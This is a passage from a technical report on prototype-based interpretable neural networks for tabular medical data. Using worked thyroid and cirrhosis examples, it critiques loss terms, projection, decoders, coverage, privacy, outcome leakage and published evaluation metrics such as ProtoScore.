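R₂ = (1/n) Σᵢ minⱼ ‖f(xᵢ) − pⱼ‖²

f(xᵢ) is the latent vector of record i, pⱼ is one of the m prototypes, and n is the number of records. R₁ is the average squared distance from a prototype to its nearest record, so it is small only if every prototype has a record close by. R₂ is the average squared distance from a record to its nearest prototype, so it is small only if every record has a prototype close by. The table shows both terms for the six abnormal TSH values, computed without an encoder.

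| Prototypes | R₁ | R₂ |
|---|---|---|
| One at 3.0 | 6.25 | 8.45 |
| One at 6.0 | 0 | 17.45 |
| Two, at 0.1 and 5.9 | 0.005 | 0.044 |

A single prototype at 6.0 has a perfect R₁ but represents only half the class. With only one prototype, R₂ alone would not help, because it is lowest at the class average of 3.0. With equal weights, the sum of the two terms is lowest at 4.25, which is still 1.25 from the nearest patient. A larger weight on R₁ moves the prototype closer to 5.5 but never all the way. A second prototype solves the problem, so a large R₁ after training may mean that the class needs more prototypes.

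Li and colleagues tested the terms on images of cars, where the network had to identify which of 11 angles the car was seen from. Without R₁, the decoded prototypes did not look like real images. Without R₂, the prototypes left out part of the data and some resembled each other. The network with all its interpretable parts classified 93.5% of the test images correctly, compared with 94.2% for a network without those parts, a difference of one image in a test set of 154. The effect on the prototypes is the more useful result, although Li and colleagues judged it by eye.

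R₁ ignores classes, so one healthy patient with a TSH of 3.0 would reduce it to zero for an abnormal prototype at 3.0. If each prototype is assigned to a class, taking the minimum over only that class's records avoids this. R₁ and R₂ also depend on the scale of the latent space. If the network shrinks all its latent vectors and prototypes to a tenth of their size, both terms fall to a hundredth of their previous values, while every record keeps the same nearest prototype. The terms can therefore be interpreted only relative to the usual distance between records.

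To save computation, Li and colleagues calculate R₁ on random batches of records, using 250 per batch for the digit images. If one patient in 1,000 has a rare subtype, about 78% of batches that size contain nobody with it. In those batches, R₁ pulls the subtype's prototype towards other patients.

ProtoPNet uses different terms, which Chen and colleagues call the cluster cost and the separation cost. For whole records, they are

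Clst = (1/n) Σᵢ (squared distance from record i to the nearest prototype of its own class)

Sep = −(1/n) Σᵢ (squared distance from record i to the nearest prototype of another class)

In ProtoPNet, each minimum also runs over all the patches of an image. *An Overview of Prototype Formulations for Interpretable Deep Learning* (2024) restates the terms for any similarity measure by replacing the smallest distance with the largest similarity. A model builder could therefore use the terms with a measure such as Gower's similarity.

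The cluster cost is R₂ with each record compared only to prototypes of its own class, but ProtoPNet's loss has no equivalent of R₁. Suppose the abnormal class has prototypes at 0.1 and 5.9 and gains a third at 12. The new prototype is not the nearest one to any record, so neither the cluster cost nor the separation cost changes, while R₁ would rise from 0.005 to 11.2.

The separation cost can push a prototype out of the data. Suppose three healthy patients have TSH values of 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5, with a healthy prototype at 2.0. Moving the abnormal prototype from 0.1 to −0.9 raises the cluster cost by 0.33 and lowers the separation cost by 1.60. If the separation cost's weight is more than about a fifth of the cluster cost's, this move lowers their weighted sum, even though TSH cannot be negative. A builder should therefore start with a small separation weight.

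### Replacing prototypes with real records

Projection brings stray prototypes back to the data by moving each one to the nearest latent vector from its own class. The prototype at −0.9 would move to 0.05, and the one at 5.9 to 6.0. *Interpretable Image Recognition with Hierarchical Prototypes* (2019) explains that gradient descent could not optimise the loss while keeping every prototype equal to some piece of training data, so training alternates between adjusting the network and projecting the prototypes.

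Projection can't supply a missing prototype. If the abnormal class has only the prototype at 3.0, projection moves it to 5.5, and the abnormal patients with a low TSH still have no prototype nearby. Projection can also change predictions. If the healthy class has a prototype at 2.0, the border between the classes moves from 2.5 to 3.75, so the prediction for a patient with a TSH of 3 changes from abnormal to healthy.

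Chen and colleagues prove a theorem about when projection leaves a correct prediction unchanged. It assumes that

- each prototype moves only a small fraction of its distance to the record,
- the same patch of the input stays closest to each prototype, which is automatic when the model compares whole records,
- every class has the same number of prototypes, m′,
- the head gives each prototype a weight of 1 for its own class and 0 for all others.

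The size of the allowed moves depends on a number δ between 0 and 1. Under these assumptions, the score of the right class can fall by at most

Δ = m′ log((1 + δ)(2 − δ))

and the score of a wrong class can rise by at most Δ. If the two highest scores are at least 2Δ apart, the prediction stays the same.

This guarantee covers few records. The product (1 + δ)(2 − δ) is always above 2, so Δ is at least 0.69 per prototype even if the prototypes hardly move. With one prototype per class, the theorem applies only if the top class's predicted probability is more than four times the runner-up's. With ten per class, as in ProtoPNet, it must be more than a million times the runner-up's.

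Two of the conditions are also hard to meet. Every prototype of the right class must lie within a distance of 1 of the record, but a patient with a TSH of 0.1 is 5.8 away from the abnormal prototype at 5.9. The classes that need several prototypes are those with clearly different subtypes, and they are likely to break this condition. The condition on the weights fails the first time ProtoPNet projects its prototypes, because the weights for other classes are then −0.5.

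The earlier guarantee from Saralajew, Holdijk and Villmann is more practical under the nearest-prototype rule, because it only requires every prototype to move by less than half the gap between the record's two distances. The patient with a TSH of 5.5 is 0.4 from the abnormal prototype at 5.9 and 3.5 from the healthy one at 2.0, so the prediction won't change if each prototype moves by less than 1.55. Projection moves the abnormal prototype by 0.1. For any other head, the builder can classify held-out records before and after projection and count how many predictions change.

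ProtoPNet and MEDIC both retrain the head after projection to recover accuracy. ProtoPNet's retraining also pushes the weights between each prototype and the other classes towards zero, so that the model relies less on reasoning such as "this is a sparrow because it doesn't look like a jay". Chen and colleagues tested ProtoPNet with six encoders on photographs of 200 bird species. Its accuracy ranged from 2.9 points higher to 3.5 points lower than that of the same encoder without prototypes. These differences reflect the whole design, so they don't measure how much accuracy projection alone would lose, on images or tables.

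### Decoding a prototype into a record

Li and colleagues display their prototypes through a decoder instead of projecting them. They argue that a continuous decoder turns two very close latent vectors into similar outputs, so a small R₁ should lead to realistic prototypes. This approach worked for handwritten digits, but Chen and colleagues say it failed to produce realistic prototypes from natural photographs, and they left the decoder out of ProtoPNet.

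A decoder for tables can fail even if the prototype coincides with the latent vectors of real patients. An encoder that only has to help recognise abnormal TSH might place patients with low and high values at the same latent point. If the decoder minimises squared error, its best output for that point is the patients' average TSH, 3.0. R₁ and R₂ would both be zero, and the reviewer would again see a normal value. The reconstruction error would reveal the problem, averaging 8.45 for these patients. A builder should check this error for each column and each class, since an overall average could hide the problem.

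Li and colleagues' images show a milder form of this effect. Their decoded cars all had the same "average" colour, and their decoded clothes had lost details such as stripes and collars. They regard this as a sign that the network had learned which details matter. A viewer can see when a photograph is blurred, but in a decoded patient record, a column that the encoder ignored may show an ordinary value, such as a potassium of 4.2. A clinician could easily think that the value mattered. Categories can also come out as fractions, and rounding each one separately may produce a record that lists a patient as both male and pregnant.

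In *Interpretable Deep Prototype-Based Neural Networks*, García-Cuesta, Manrique and Ionescu (2025) stacked four layers of prototypes and classified 98.05% of handwritten digits correctly. Prototypes from the first layer decoded into clear digits, but those from the last two layers were almost indistinguishable. They also trained a single-layer network with its prototypes fixed at random values. Accuracy was comparable and the decoded prototypes were sharp, probably because the encoder learned to place real digits around the fixed points. A reviewer looking at a realistic decoded prototype can therefore learn more about the encoder and decoder than about how the prototype was chosen.

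They also trained a network to distinguish zeros from all other digits. One prototype decoded into a clear zero, and the 12 test images closest to it were all zeros. But the head's weights linked this prototype mainly to the "others" class, with a share of 66%. The network was 99.83% accurate, so the mismatch could not be detected from its accuracy. Anyone who displays a decoded prototype should show its weight for each class beside it.

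### Keeping prototypes apart

Several prototypes of a class can describe the same patients. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *This Looks Distinctly Like That*, attribute this to neural collapse. Late in training, the classification loss pulls the latent vectors of each class towards their average, and the prototypes of that class move with them. The same process could merge patients with low and high TSH, as in the decoder example.

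MEDIC counters this by rewarding distance between prototypes. This diversity term has no lower bound, because moving the prototypes farther apart always reduces it. MEDIC's loss has no closeness term to offset this, so only the classification error can keep the prototypes near the data during training.

Adding R₁ would stop the prototypes from drifting without limit, but it would not keep them inside the data. For two prototypes on the six abnormal TSH values, with equal weights on R₁ and the diversity term, the sum of the two terms is lowest at −0.95 and 7.2, each one unit outside the range of the patients' values. With a tenth of that weight on diversity, the prototypes would settle at −0.05 and 6.3, still outside that range. A builder could instead reward distance only up to a chosen limit, so that the diversity term stops pushing two prototypes apart once they are clearly different.

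Projection can turn this drift into duplicates. Prototypes that have drifted to TSH values of 9, 12 and 20 all land on the most extreme patient in the data, who has a TSH of 6.2. A reviewer can then see three copies of the same patient, even though the term was meant to make the prototypes different.

Jia and colleagues argue that the classification loss tends to overpower penalties of this kind, so they use a strict constraint. In their image network, the prototypes of each class are vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other. In the notation of linear algebra, UᵀU = I, where the columns of U are the prototypes. Two such vectors can never coincide. A latent vector f gets the class score

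E = Σₖ σₖ (uₖᵀf)²

where uₖ is a prototype and σₖ, which cannot be negative, is its learned importance. They report state-of-the-art accuracy on image benchmarks with similar-looking classes.

The constraint would work badly for some tables. Patients with mild and severe kidney disease may differ from healthy people in the same direction but by different amounts, and prototypes at right angles cannot represent both. Squaring also removes the sign, so if standardised TSH were one of the latent coordinates, a patient two standard deviations below average would match a prototype on that coordinate as well as a patient two above. The displayed case could then show the opposite of the patient's condition. Keeping prototypes at right angles also doesn't move them closer to real records, so a builder would still need projection or a closeness term.

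### How many prototypes to keep

ProtoPNet has ten prototypes per class, or 2,000 for the 200 bird species. In *Overlooked and Underutilized*, Karolczak and Stefanowski criticise fixing the number per class because the total grows with the number of classes and soon exceeds what a reviewer can keep in mind. They call for experiments on how the number of prototypes affects people's performance and response times.

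An alternative is to choose how similar two records must be and let that determine the number of prototypes. Bien and Tibshirani did this in 2011 by treating prototype selection as a set-cover problem, in which a prototype covers all records within a chosen radius. Their method looks for the set of prototypes with the lowest sum of three terms: the number of records that no prototype of their own class covers, the number that a prototype of another class covers, and a fixed penalty for each prototype. The table shows how many real records are needed to cover the six abnormal TSH values.

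| Radius | Prototypes needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3 | 0.1, 5.5 and 6.0 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 0.1 and 6.0 |
| 5.5 | 1 | 5.5, which also covers every healthy patient in the example |

The radius is easier to discuss with a clinician than the number of prototypes, because she can judge whether two patients with TSH values of 5.5 and 6.0 are alike. The penalty for each prototype needs to be chosen just as carefully, because raising it removes the prototypes of small groups first. For example, if it exceeds the penalty for leaving three records uncovered, the method drops the prototype for the three patients with a low TSH.

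A short list of typical cases can give the impression that all patients look like them. MMD-critic, which Karolczak and Stefanowski mention as a post-hoc method in their MEDIC paper, therefore adds "criticisms" to its prototypes to alert a reviewer to patients the prototypes don't describe. It picks prototypes whose distribution resembles that of the whole table, as measured by maximum mean discrepancy. The criticisms are atypical records from places where the prototypes represent the data poorly. If the prototypes have TSH values of 0.1 and 6.0, a patient with a TSH of 40 would be a natural criticism.

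Other methods start with too many prototypes and remove some. Jia and colleagues penalise the importances σₖ and set any that would fall below zero to zero, which switches off the prototype. ProtoPNet can remove prototypes whose nearest training patches come from a mixture of classes, since these prototypes usually show the background of a photograph. In tabular data, this rule would remove a prototype labelled abnormal at a TSH of 3.0, surrounded by healthy patients. It could also remove a prototype for real patients near the border between classes, whom doctors may find hardest to classify.

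MEDIC ended with just 14 different prototypes for cirrhosis. The MEDIC paper attributes this to running out of informative patterns, but there are other possible reasons. Stray prototypes may have landed on the same part during projection, as in the TSH example. The parts also have few possible values after binning. A part that combines bilirubin in three bins with two yes-or-no columns can take at most 12 forms, so duplicates would arise even by chance. The count is therefore weak evidence about how many patterns the disease has. A builder can record how far each prototype moves during projection, because several long moves to the same part would point to strays.

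### The Geometric Validity Triad

In *Overlooked and Underutilized*, Karolczak and Stefanowski argue that checking a model takes three kinds of explanation, which they call the Geometric Validity Triad.

| What to check | Type of explanation | Question for the thyroid model |
|---|---|---|
| Axes | Feature importance, which scores how much each column matters | Does the model rely on TSH or on the patient's record number? |
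| Decision boundary | Counterfactuals, the smallest changes that would alter the class | How far would TSH have to fall for the prediction to change? |
| Data manifold | Prototypes | Do patients like this exist? |

The Triad explains why the first two kinds of explanation are not enough. A list of important columns can't show which combinations of values occur. A counterfactual may describe somebody who could not exist, such as Karolczak and Stefanowski's example of a ten-year-old with a PhD. They argue that prototypes provide the missing check by confirming that a model is "interpolating between known examples" and not extrapolating into sparse regions. Their argument is conceptual, and they don't test it in an experiment.

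The claim about interpolation is too strong, because projection makes every prototype a real record, or part of one, whatever the model has learned. Even a badly trained network would have prototypes that match real records, so finding such matches is little evidence of the network's quality.

A real record can also be an outlier. Suppose a typing error has turned one patient's TSH from 5.0 into 50. If training pushes a prototype beyond the other patients, say to 40, projection moves it to the erroneous record. A builder can look for such cases by measuring the distance from each prototype to the next few records of its class. The two other patients nearest to the prototype at 6.0 are 0.2 and 0.5 away, while the nearest to the prototype at 50 is 43.8 away.

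Using real patients as prototypes doesn't stop a model from extrapolating to new patients either. If somebody enters a new patient's TSH as 600, the model still matches it to the nearest prototype, 6.0, and predicts "abnormal". The reviewer is shown a real patient even though the new value is far outside the data.

Karolczak and Stefanowski suggest a more useful check, treating a large distance from every prototype as a warning that the record is unlike the training data. The distance of 594 would be a clear warning here. The warning may not appear if the distance is measured in a latent space. The encoders of Li and colleagues' digit network and of ProtoPNet both end with a function that squeezes every coordinate into the range from 0 to 1. If a coordinate depended on TSH through the S-shaped curve 1/(1 + e^(4 − TSH)), a TSH of 10 would become 0.998 and a TSH of 600 would become 1.000. The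 builder should therefore measure this distance in the original features, even if the model classifies in a latent space.

Karolczak and Stefanowski claim that prototype parts show which combinations of values frequently occur together. Projection guarantees only that at least one training record contains each part. MEDIC's longest cirrhosis prototype combines seven columns of three bins each with two yes-or-no columns, which allows 8,748 combinations for 312 patients. The prototype might match many patients or just one. Printing the number of matching training records beside each part, split by class, would show how common each combination is.

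The three checks also overlap more than the Triad suggests. Under the nearest-prototype rule, the prototypes and the distance determine the decision boundary exactly, so a reviewer can calculate the tipping point from them, as with the glucose value of 5.9 in the first diabetes example. Karolczak and Stefanowski themselves mention newer counterfactual methods that search only where training records are dense. The Triad seems most useful as a set of questions about a model, each of which the builder can answer by any method that works.

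### The privacy cost of showing real patients

Projection exposes patients' records, or parts of them. Karolczak and Stefanowski warn that this creates severe risks under privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. An attacker might work out that a particular person's record was in the training data, which could reveal a diagnosis if the table covers only people with one disease. An attacker might also match the record with another dataset to find a name. Removing names does little to protect an 83-year-old with a rare combination of diagnoses. The risk grows if a hospital shares its model with others, because the model includes the prototypes. ProtoGate needs all its training records to make a prediction, so a hospital that shared it would have to share those records too.

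Parts reveal less than complete records, but a part with nine conditions that fits only one patient still describes that patient. Karolczak and Stefanowski recommend synthetic prototypes that follow the data's distribution and satisfy differential privacy, which mathematically guarantees that adding or removing any one person's record would barely change what the model reveals.

This protection is hardest to provide for small groups. A common method adds random noise to an average, in proportion to how much one patient could change it. If TSH values can range from 0 to 10, one patient among 1,000 can change the average by at most 0.01, so the noise is harmless. One patient among three can change it by as much as 3.3, and noise that large could easily move the prototype for three patients with a low TSH into the normal range.

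## Testing whether the displayed prototype explains the prediction

Projection guarantees that every prototype is a real record or part of one, but a real record can still be a poor explanation. It may be an outlier, the encoder may have matched it to the patient for reasons nobody can see, or the classification head may give it almost no weight. A builder can check for these faults using records held out of training, before any clinician sees the display. The seven checks below cover the prototypes, how the model uses them, and new records that resemble nothing in the training data.

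### Density around each prototype

The builder averages the distances from a prototype to its k nearest records of the same class, then divides the result by those neighbours' average distance to their own k nearest records of that class. A ratio near 1 means the prototype is about as close to real records as they are to each other. The table uses k = 2 and the six abnormal TSH values from the thyroid example (0.05, 0.1, 0.15, 5.5, 6.0 and 6.2).

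| Prototype | Average distance to its two nearest patients | Same average for those two patients | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 (a real patient) | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.06 | 6.0 |
| 3.0 | 2.68 | 0.34 | 7.9 |

The first two prototypes are about equally far from their neighbours, but the patients with a low TSH are all within 0.1 of each other. Unlike the plain distance, the ratio therefore shows that a prototype at 0.5, which is a normal TSH, lies well outside their group.

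If a learned prototype has a high ratio, the builder can project it onto a real record. If the prototype is already a real record, the builder should check it for a typing error and, if necessary, replace it with a more typical record.

The builder counts the training records that meet all the conditions in a prototype part and compares that count with the number expected by chance. For example, if three unrelated conditions hold for 50%, 40% and 30% of 312 patients, about 19 patients would be expected to meet all three. A part that matches 60 patients describes a real combination, but one that matches 19 may only list three common values.

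### Coverage

Coverage is the share of held-out records that have a prototype of their own class within a chosen radius. According to *What is Different Between These Datasets?* (2024), which uses prototypes to explain how two tables differ, a larger radius makes the explanation more general and requires fewer prototypes, but each prototype represents its neighbourhood less faithfully. A builder can plot coverage against the radius to avoid relying on a single radius.

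The overall figure can hide a group that no prototype describes. In this invented example, a rare subtype has almost no coverage.

| | Patients | Covered | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common form of the disease | 970 | 912 | 94% |
| Rare subtype | 30 | 6 | 20% |
| All | 1,000 | 918 | 92% |

The remedy is to add prototypes among the uncovered records. *Prototype selection for interpretable classification* (2012) presents Bien and Tibshirani's set-cover method, which works with any measure of dissimilarity, so a builder can use HVDM or one minus Gower's similarity. The method also counts the records that have a prototype of the wrong class within the radius, and a builder should do the same.

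Adding prototypes never lowers coverage, so high coverage may only mean that there are many prototypes. To check, the builder can compare the trained prototypes with the same number of real records drawn at random from each class. If the trained prototypes cover no more than the random records, training has not made them more representative.

### Whether the model's matches look like matches

In the third check, the builder ranks the prototypes for each held-out record twice, once by the model's latent distance and once by a distance in the original features, and counts how many prototypes are in the top three of both rankings. Some disagreement is normal, because an encoder is useful only if it improves on the raw distance. Disagreement is worrying when the displayed prototype and the record share few of the properties a reviewer reads.

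*This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) describes a gap in prototype-based image networks between similarity in the latent space and similarity in the input. In two experiments, specially crafted noise and JPEG compression artefacts misled ProtoPNet's matching. Tabular data has similar artefacts, for example when one laboratory rounds its results differently from another. *Birds look like cars* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) takes an attacker's perspective on image networks that are meant to be interpretable by design. Karolczak and Stefanowski cite it for the example of a classifier that uses car reflectors to characterise a bird species. A hospital that buys a model should therefore read its prototypes and also test how the model uses them.

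The MEDIC paper contains enough detail to try the check on tabular data. Karolczak and Stefanowski publish the record of one cirrhosis patient, for whom MEDIC predicted death, and the five prototypes it rated most similar. The similarity scores in the table come from their paper, and the counts of conditions met come from this report's comparison of the patient's values with each prototype.

| Rank | Similarity | Conditions met | Conditions not met (patient's value) |
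|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.864 | 4 of 7 | liver not enlarged (enlarged); SGOT 80–144 (71); triglycerides at least 172 (125) |
| 2 | 0.846 | 1 of 4 | liver not enlarged (enlarged); cholesterol at least 667 (370); copper at least 103.76 (42) |
| 3 | 0.834 | 3 of 6 | liver not enlarged (enlarged); days since registration at least 2,343 (1,217); SGOT 80–144 (71) |
| 4 | 0.824 | 4 of 9 | liver not enlarged (enlarged); days since registration at least 2,343 (1,217); SGOT 80–144 (71); albumin at least 3.82 (2.27); prothrombin time below 10.52 (11) |
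| 5 | 0.798 | 4 of 8 | liver not enlarged (enlarged); SGOT 80–144 (71); triglycerides at least 172 (125); prothrombin time below 10.52 (11) |

SGOT is a liver enzyme. The paper prints the first prototype's upper limit for another enzyme, ALP, as 366, but its list of bins gives 3,668, which the table uses. With a limit of 366, the patient would meet only 3 of the 7 conditions.

Whether MEDIC's ranking follows the prototypes' conditions depends on whether one counts the share or the number of conditions the patient meets. The patient meets the largest shares in three of the 14 published prototypes (2 of 3 conditions in one and 3 of 5 in the other two). None of these is in MEDIC's top five, but a random ranking would also leave out all three about 23% of the time. The patient meets the largest number of conditions, four, in three other prototypes. All of these are in the top five, though counting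 this way favours long prototypes. MEDIC's second-ranked prototype is the worst of the 14 by both measures. The patient meets only one of its conditions, the absence of spider-like blood vessels on the skin, yet its similarity is 0.846.

A doctor therefore can't conclude from a high similarity score that the patient has the properties listed in the prototype. The paper's own explanation could lead readers to make this mistake. It lists the absence of an enlarged liver among the signals that contributed to the classification, although the patient's liver is enlarged. It also mentions elevated triglycerides, although the patient's value falls in the lowest bin.

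The 14 prototypes also omit the patient's most obvious signs of severe disease. The record lists fluid in the abdomen, swelling and an albumin level of 2.27, far below the clinical limit of 3.5, but no prototype includes fluid, swelling or the low albumin bin. A doctor might well agree with the prediction for reasons the display doesn't show.

None of this shows that the prediction is wrong. MEDIC may have matched a prototype to a part of the record that covers other columns, and its small network may have learned that two different-looking parts carry the same risk. The check covers only one patient, whom the researchers chose as an example. It also treats a small mismatch, such as an SGOT of 71 instead of 80, the same as a large one. A builder would need to repeat the check on all held-out patients to find out how common such matches are.

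One remedy is to print the conditions that the patient meets and fails beside each prototype, along with the part of the record that MEDIC matched. *Alike Parts* (Karolczak and Stefanowski, 2026) uses feature importance scores to highlight the most relevant features that a record shares with its nearest prototype. For the second-ranked prototype above, highlighting only the shared features would hide the three mismatches, so a display should show the mismatches too. A stricter remedy is to replace the small network with a readable measure, such as the share of conditions met, then retrain the head and see how much accuracy the model loses.

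### A column that contains the outcome

Four of the five displayed prototypes have a condition on N_Days, including the top-ranked one, where this is one of the four conditions that the patient meets. According to the dataset's documentation, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Cirrhosis Patient Survival Prediction* (2023), N_Days is the number of days from registration to the earliest of death, transplantation and the study's analysis in July 1986. This confirms the earlier suspicion that the count stops when a patient dies.

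The Mayo Clinic recruited the patients between 1974 and 1984, so by the column's definition, anyone still alive in July 1986 without a transplant has a count of at least about 550 days. A lower count means that the patient died or had a transplant. This pattern follows from the study dates, so the model can learn it without learning anything about the liver. If the patient in the example did die, as MEDIC predicted, the 1,217 days are the time from registration to death.

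A patient newly registered at a clinic has a count of zero, which puts them in MEDIC's lowest bin with every patient followed for less than 2,152 days. All new patients would match the short-follow-up condition, however healthy they were. A reviewer should reject the column for this reason even if the model scores well on held-out records, because those records contain the same leak.

The repository lists N_Days under the role "Other" and does not count it among the 17 features. The MEDIC paper describes the column once as the time since registration and once as the length of hospital stays. The second description is more dangerous because a clinician could find it plausible that hospital stays predict survival. Prototypes expressed in the original features help here because they show the column's name, which a reviewer can question. But the reviewer has to look up when each value became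 known, and the builder has to remove the column and retrain every method before comparing accuracy again.

According to the documentation, the data preparation also replaced missing values with averages. If the patient's triglyceride value was filled in this way, two of the five prototypes match the patient on a value that nobody measured.

### Whether the displayed prototypes carry the score

When the head has learned weights, the nearest prototypes may not decide the class. To test for this, the builder calculates how much each prototype adds to the predicted class's lead over the runner-up. Suppose a display shows the three nearest of 14 prototypes, and the model predicts death with a lead of 1.2 over survival (invented numbers). If the three contribute 0.3 and the other eleven 0.9, the displayed prototypes account for a quarter of the lead. If the three contribute −0.3 and the others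 1.5, the displayed prototypes lower death's score relative to survival, even though the model predicts death.

The builder can repeat this for every held-out record and report how often the displayed prototypes alone give the same class as the whole model. If the figure is low, the display or the head needs to change. The display could show the prototypes with the largest contributions and their distances, or the builder could replace the head with the nearest-prototype rule.

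Contributions are harder to calculate for a head that uses distances directly, as MEDIC's does. If two prototypes each have a weight of −1 for death, one at a distance of 5 contributes −5 and one at a distance of 0.1 contributes −0.1. The distant prototype therefore seems to matter far more. Subtracting each prototype's average distance over the training records first helps. If both averages are 2, the contributions become −3 and +1.9, and the close match counts as evidence for death. The MEDIC paper doesn't publish the head's weights, so readers can't run this check on its cirrhosis patient from the paper alone.

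The number of prototypes similar to an input does not show how many affected the prediction. In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025) count a prototype as active for an image if its similarity is more than a tenth of the highest similarity. On bird photographs, an average of 1,348 of ProtoPNet's 2,000 prototypes were active, compared with 68 of PIPNet's 858. But 99.3% of the weights in ProtoPNet's head were practically zero, which leaves about 14 prototypes per class with any influence. Most of the active prototypes therefore had practically no effect on the predicted class's score.

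### Stability across training runs

Because training starts from random values, two runs on the same table can be equally accurate but learn different prototypes. The builder should train the model perhaps ten times with different random seeds and find the prototype that each run would display for the same held-out patient. Suppose these ten prototypes are 0.4 apart on average in the original features, while two random prototypes of the same class are 2.0 apart. The display is then fairly stable. If the ten were 1.9 apart instead, the choice of prototype would be close to arbitrary.

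An unstable prototype can still explain the prediction of the one model the clinic uses. But a doctor shouldn't treat it as a discovery about the disease, since another training run might have produced a different pattern. Whoever approved the model also has to review the prototypes after each retraining. A builder can reduce the instability by using fewer prototypes or keeping only those that recur in most runs, as long as the model remains accurate.

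The builder has to compare runs in the original features because the coordinates of two latent spaces don't correspond. In *From Confusion to Clarity*, Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) instead decode the prototypes of each other run into inputs and encode those inputs with the model under test, so that all the prototypes are in one latent space. This adds the decoder's errors to the differences between runs.

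### Removing a prototype

If a displayed prototype explains a prediction, removing it should lower the predicted class's score. To test this, the builder deletes the nearest prototype for each held-out record, leaves the rest of the model unchanged, and records how much the score falls. Deleting a random prototype of the same class gives a baseline. If the two changes are about equal, the display shows the wrong prototype.

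Duplicate prototypes can make this test misleading. If a patient's nearest prototype has an identical copy, deleting only one of them changes nothing under the nearest-prototype rule, even though the prototype determines the class. MEDIC's models contain such copies, so the builder has to delete all of them together. In a head that uses distances, setting a deleted prototype's distance to zero would make it a perfect match. Replacing the distance with the average distance avoids this.

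Deleting a prototype without retraining shows whether the model uses it. Retraining after the deletion shows whether other prototypes can take over its role. Schlinge and colleagues used ProtoPNet's pruning step to remove about 108 of the 2,000 bird prototypes, choosing those not clearly tied to one class, and accuracy fell from 70.2% to 69.1%. On photographs of cars, removing about 175 of 1,960 prototypes lowered accuracy from 82.6% to 81.8%. They conclude that these prototypes still played a significant role, but the standard deviations over four runs were between 0.6 and 1.8 points, so the drops could be due to chance.

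### Distance as a warning, and how an encoder defeats it

A large distance between a record and its nearest prototype can serve as a warning that the record is unlike the training data. The builder measures this distance for each held-out record and sets the warning threshold at, say, the 99th percentile. The system then flags about 1% of ordinary patients and may flag most of the unusual ones. If it flags many ordinary patients from one group, the prototypes probably don't cover that group.

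The encoder can place a strange record close to a prototype, as it did with the TSH of 600 in the thyroid example. It can also ignore a column that didn't help separate the training classes. A patient with an impossible potassium value is then encoded to the same point as an otherwise identical patient with a normal value. ProtoGate can also ignore a column by masking it.

MEDIC discards differences between values in the same bin before they reach the encoder. Its highest bilirubin bin runs from 3.43 mg/dL to infinity, so values of 3.5 and 3,500 produce the same input, and no later layer can distinguish them. Karolczak and Stefanowski suggest replacing the infinite ends with physiological limits when presenting the bins to doctors. A clinic would also have to make the system reject values beyond those limits, because changing the label doesn't change the input.

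The head determines how confident the model's prediction is for a distant record. Saralajew and colleagues cite a proof that networks whose similarities shrink towards zero with distance give low-confidence predictions far from all prototypes. For example, a model without an encoder might compare a TSH of 600 with the thyroid prototypes at 2 and 6. If similarity is e^(−d), where d is the distance, both similarities are practically zero, so equally weighted classes get 50% each. If the scores are minus the squared distances, they are −357,604 and −352,836, and the model gives a probability of practically 100% that the TSH is abnormal. The proof concerns distances in the space where the head measures them, so the model can still give a confident prediction for a strange record if the encoder places it near a prototype.

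Measuring distance in the original features avoids the encoder, but in a wide table, one impossible value can go unnoticed because it adds too little to the total distance. For two records with 500 independent standardised columns, the squared distance averages 1,000 and typically varies by about 63. A value 10 standard deviations above average adds about 99, or 1.6 times the usual variation, which is too little to cross a limit that only 1% of ordinary records exceed. A builder should check every column against its plausible range before calculating any distance.

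### What the published metrics measure

Monke and colleagues combine nine metrics into a framework called ProtoScore. Seven follow Co-12, an existing list of twelve properties of good explanations, and two are specific to prototypes. Each metric is meant to give a score between 0 and 1, and the overall score is the average of these. The table shows four of the metrics for two of the ten models they tested on ECG200, a set of heartbeat signals. MAP and MSP are two methods of learning prototypes for signals.

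| | First MAP model | First MSP model |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness: share of records with the same predicted class as their prototype | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Consistency: closeness of prototypes between runs | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Confidence: closeness of records to their nearest prototype | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Input completeness: share of data clusters with a representative prototype | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Total of all nine metrics | 0.65 | 0.59 |

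The separate scores are more informative than the average, because the MSP model has a respectable average even though none of its prototypes represents a cluster. Input completeness is also limited by the number of prototypes, which was four in every model. The first MAP model's score of 0.67 means that its prototypes represented four of six clusters. The later MAP models scored 0.80 and 0.57, which fits four of five clusters and four of seven. These differences may reflect only the number of clusters, not the prototypes.

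The correctness metric is a weak test of an explanation. It measures whether the model predicts the same class for a record and for its decoded prototype, so a display could show random cases that the model assigns to that class and still get a perfect score.

Several metrics depend on the scale of the latent space. Consistency, for example, is e to the power of minus the average distance between matching prototypes. Suppose a network divides all its latent vectors and prototypes by ten, and its other layers compensate so that no prediction changes. Under the published formulas, the first MAP model's consistency would rise from 0.28 to 0.88 and its confidence from 0.67 to 0.96, while its score for keeping prototypes apart would fall from 0.43 to 0.04. Its total would rise from 0.65 to 0.70, which would be the highest in the comparison.

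Monke and colleagues intend ProtoScore for various types of data, but a builder would have to adapt it for tables. It requires a latent space and a decoder. GLVQ has neither, and MEDIC has no decoder, although a builder could use the real training parts behind its prototypes instead. One metric adds random noise with a standard deviation of 5% of the average range of the values. In a table with two columns, one spanning 10 units and the other 2,000, that standard deviation would be about 50, five times the whole range of the first column. The builder would have to scale the columns first and find another way to change categorical values. The metric for the number of prototypes also ignores their size, so it would give four complete rows of 500 columns the same score as four parts with three conditions each.

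Karolczak and Stefanowski criticise ProtoScore for prioritising how well prototypes distinguish classes over whether they lie where the data are. That seems only partly fair, since input completeness is a rough measure of coverage.

Schlinge and colleagues apply 22 metrics, 13 of them new, to ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIPNet on four sets of photographs. Some metrics compare prototypes with the known outlines and parts of birds, which have no counterpart in an ordinary table. One group that would transfer well adds noise to the pixels outside the highlighted region. If a prototype's similarity then changes, the display has left out something that the model used. The same test on ProtoGate would change the columns that the display leaves out. The gating network takes the whole record as input, so changing one of those columns could alter the masks and change which neighbours the model retrieves.

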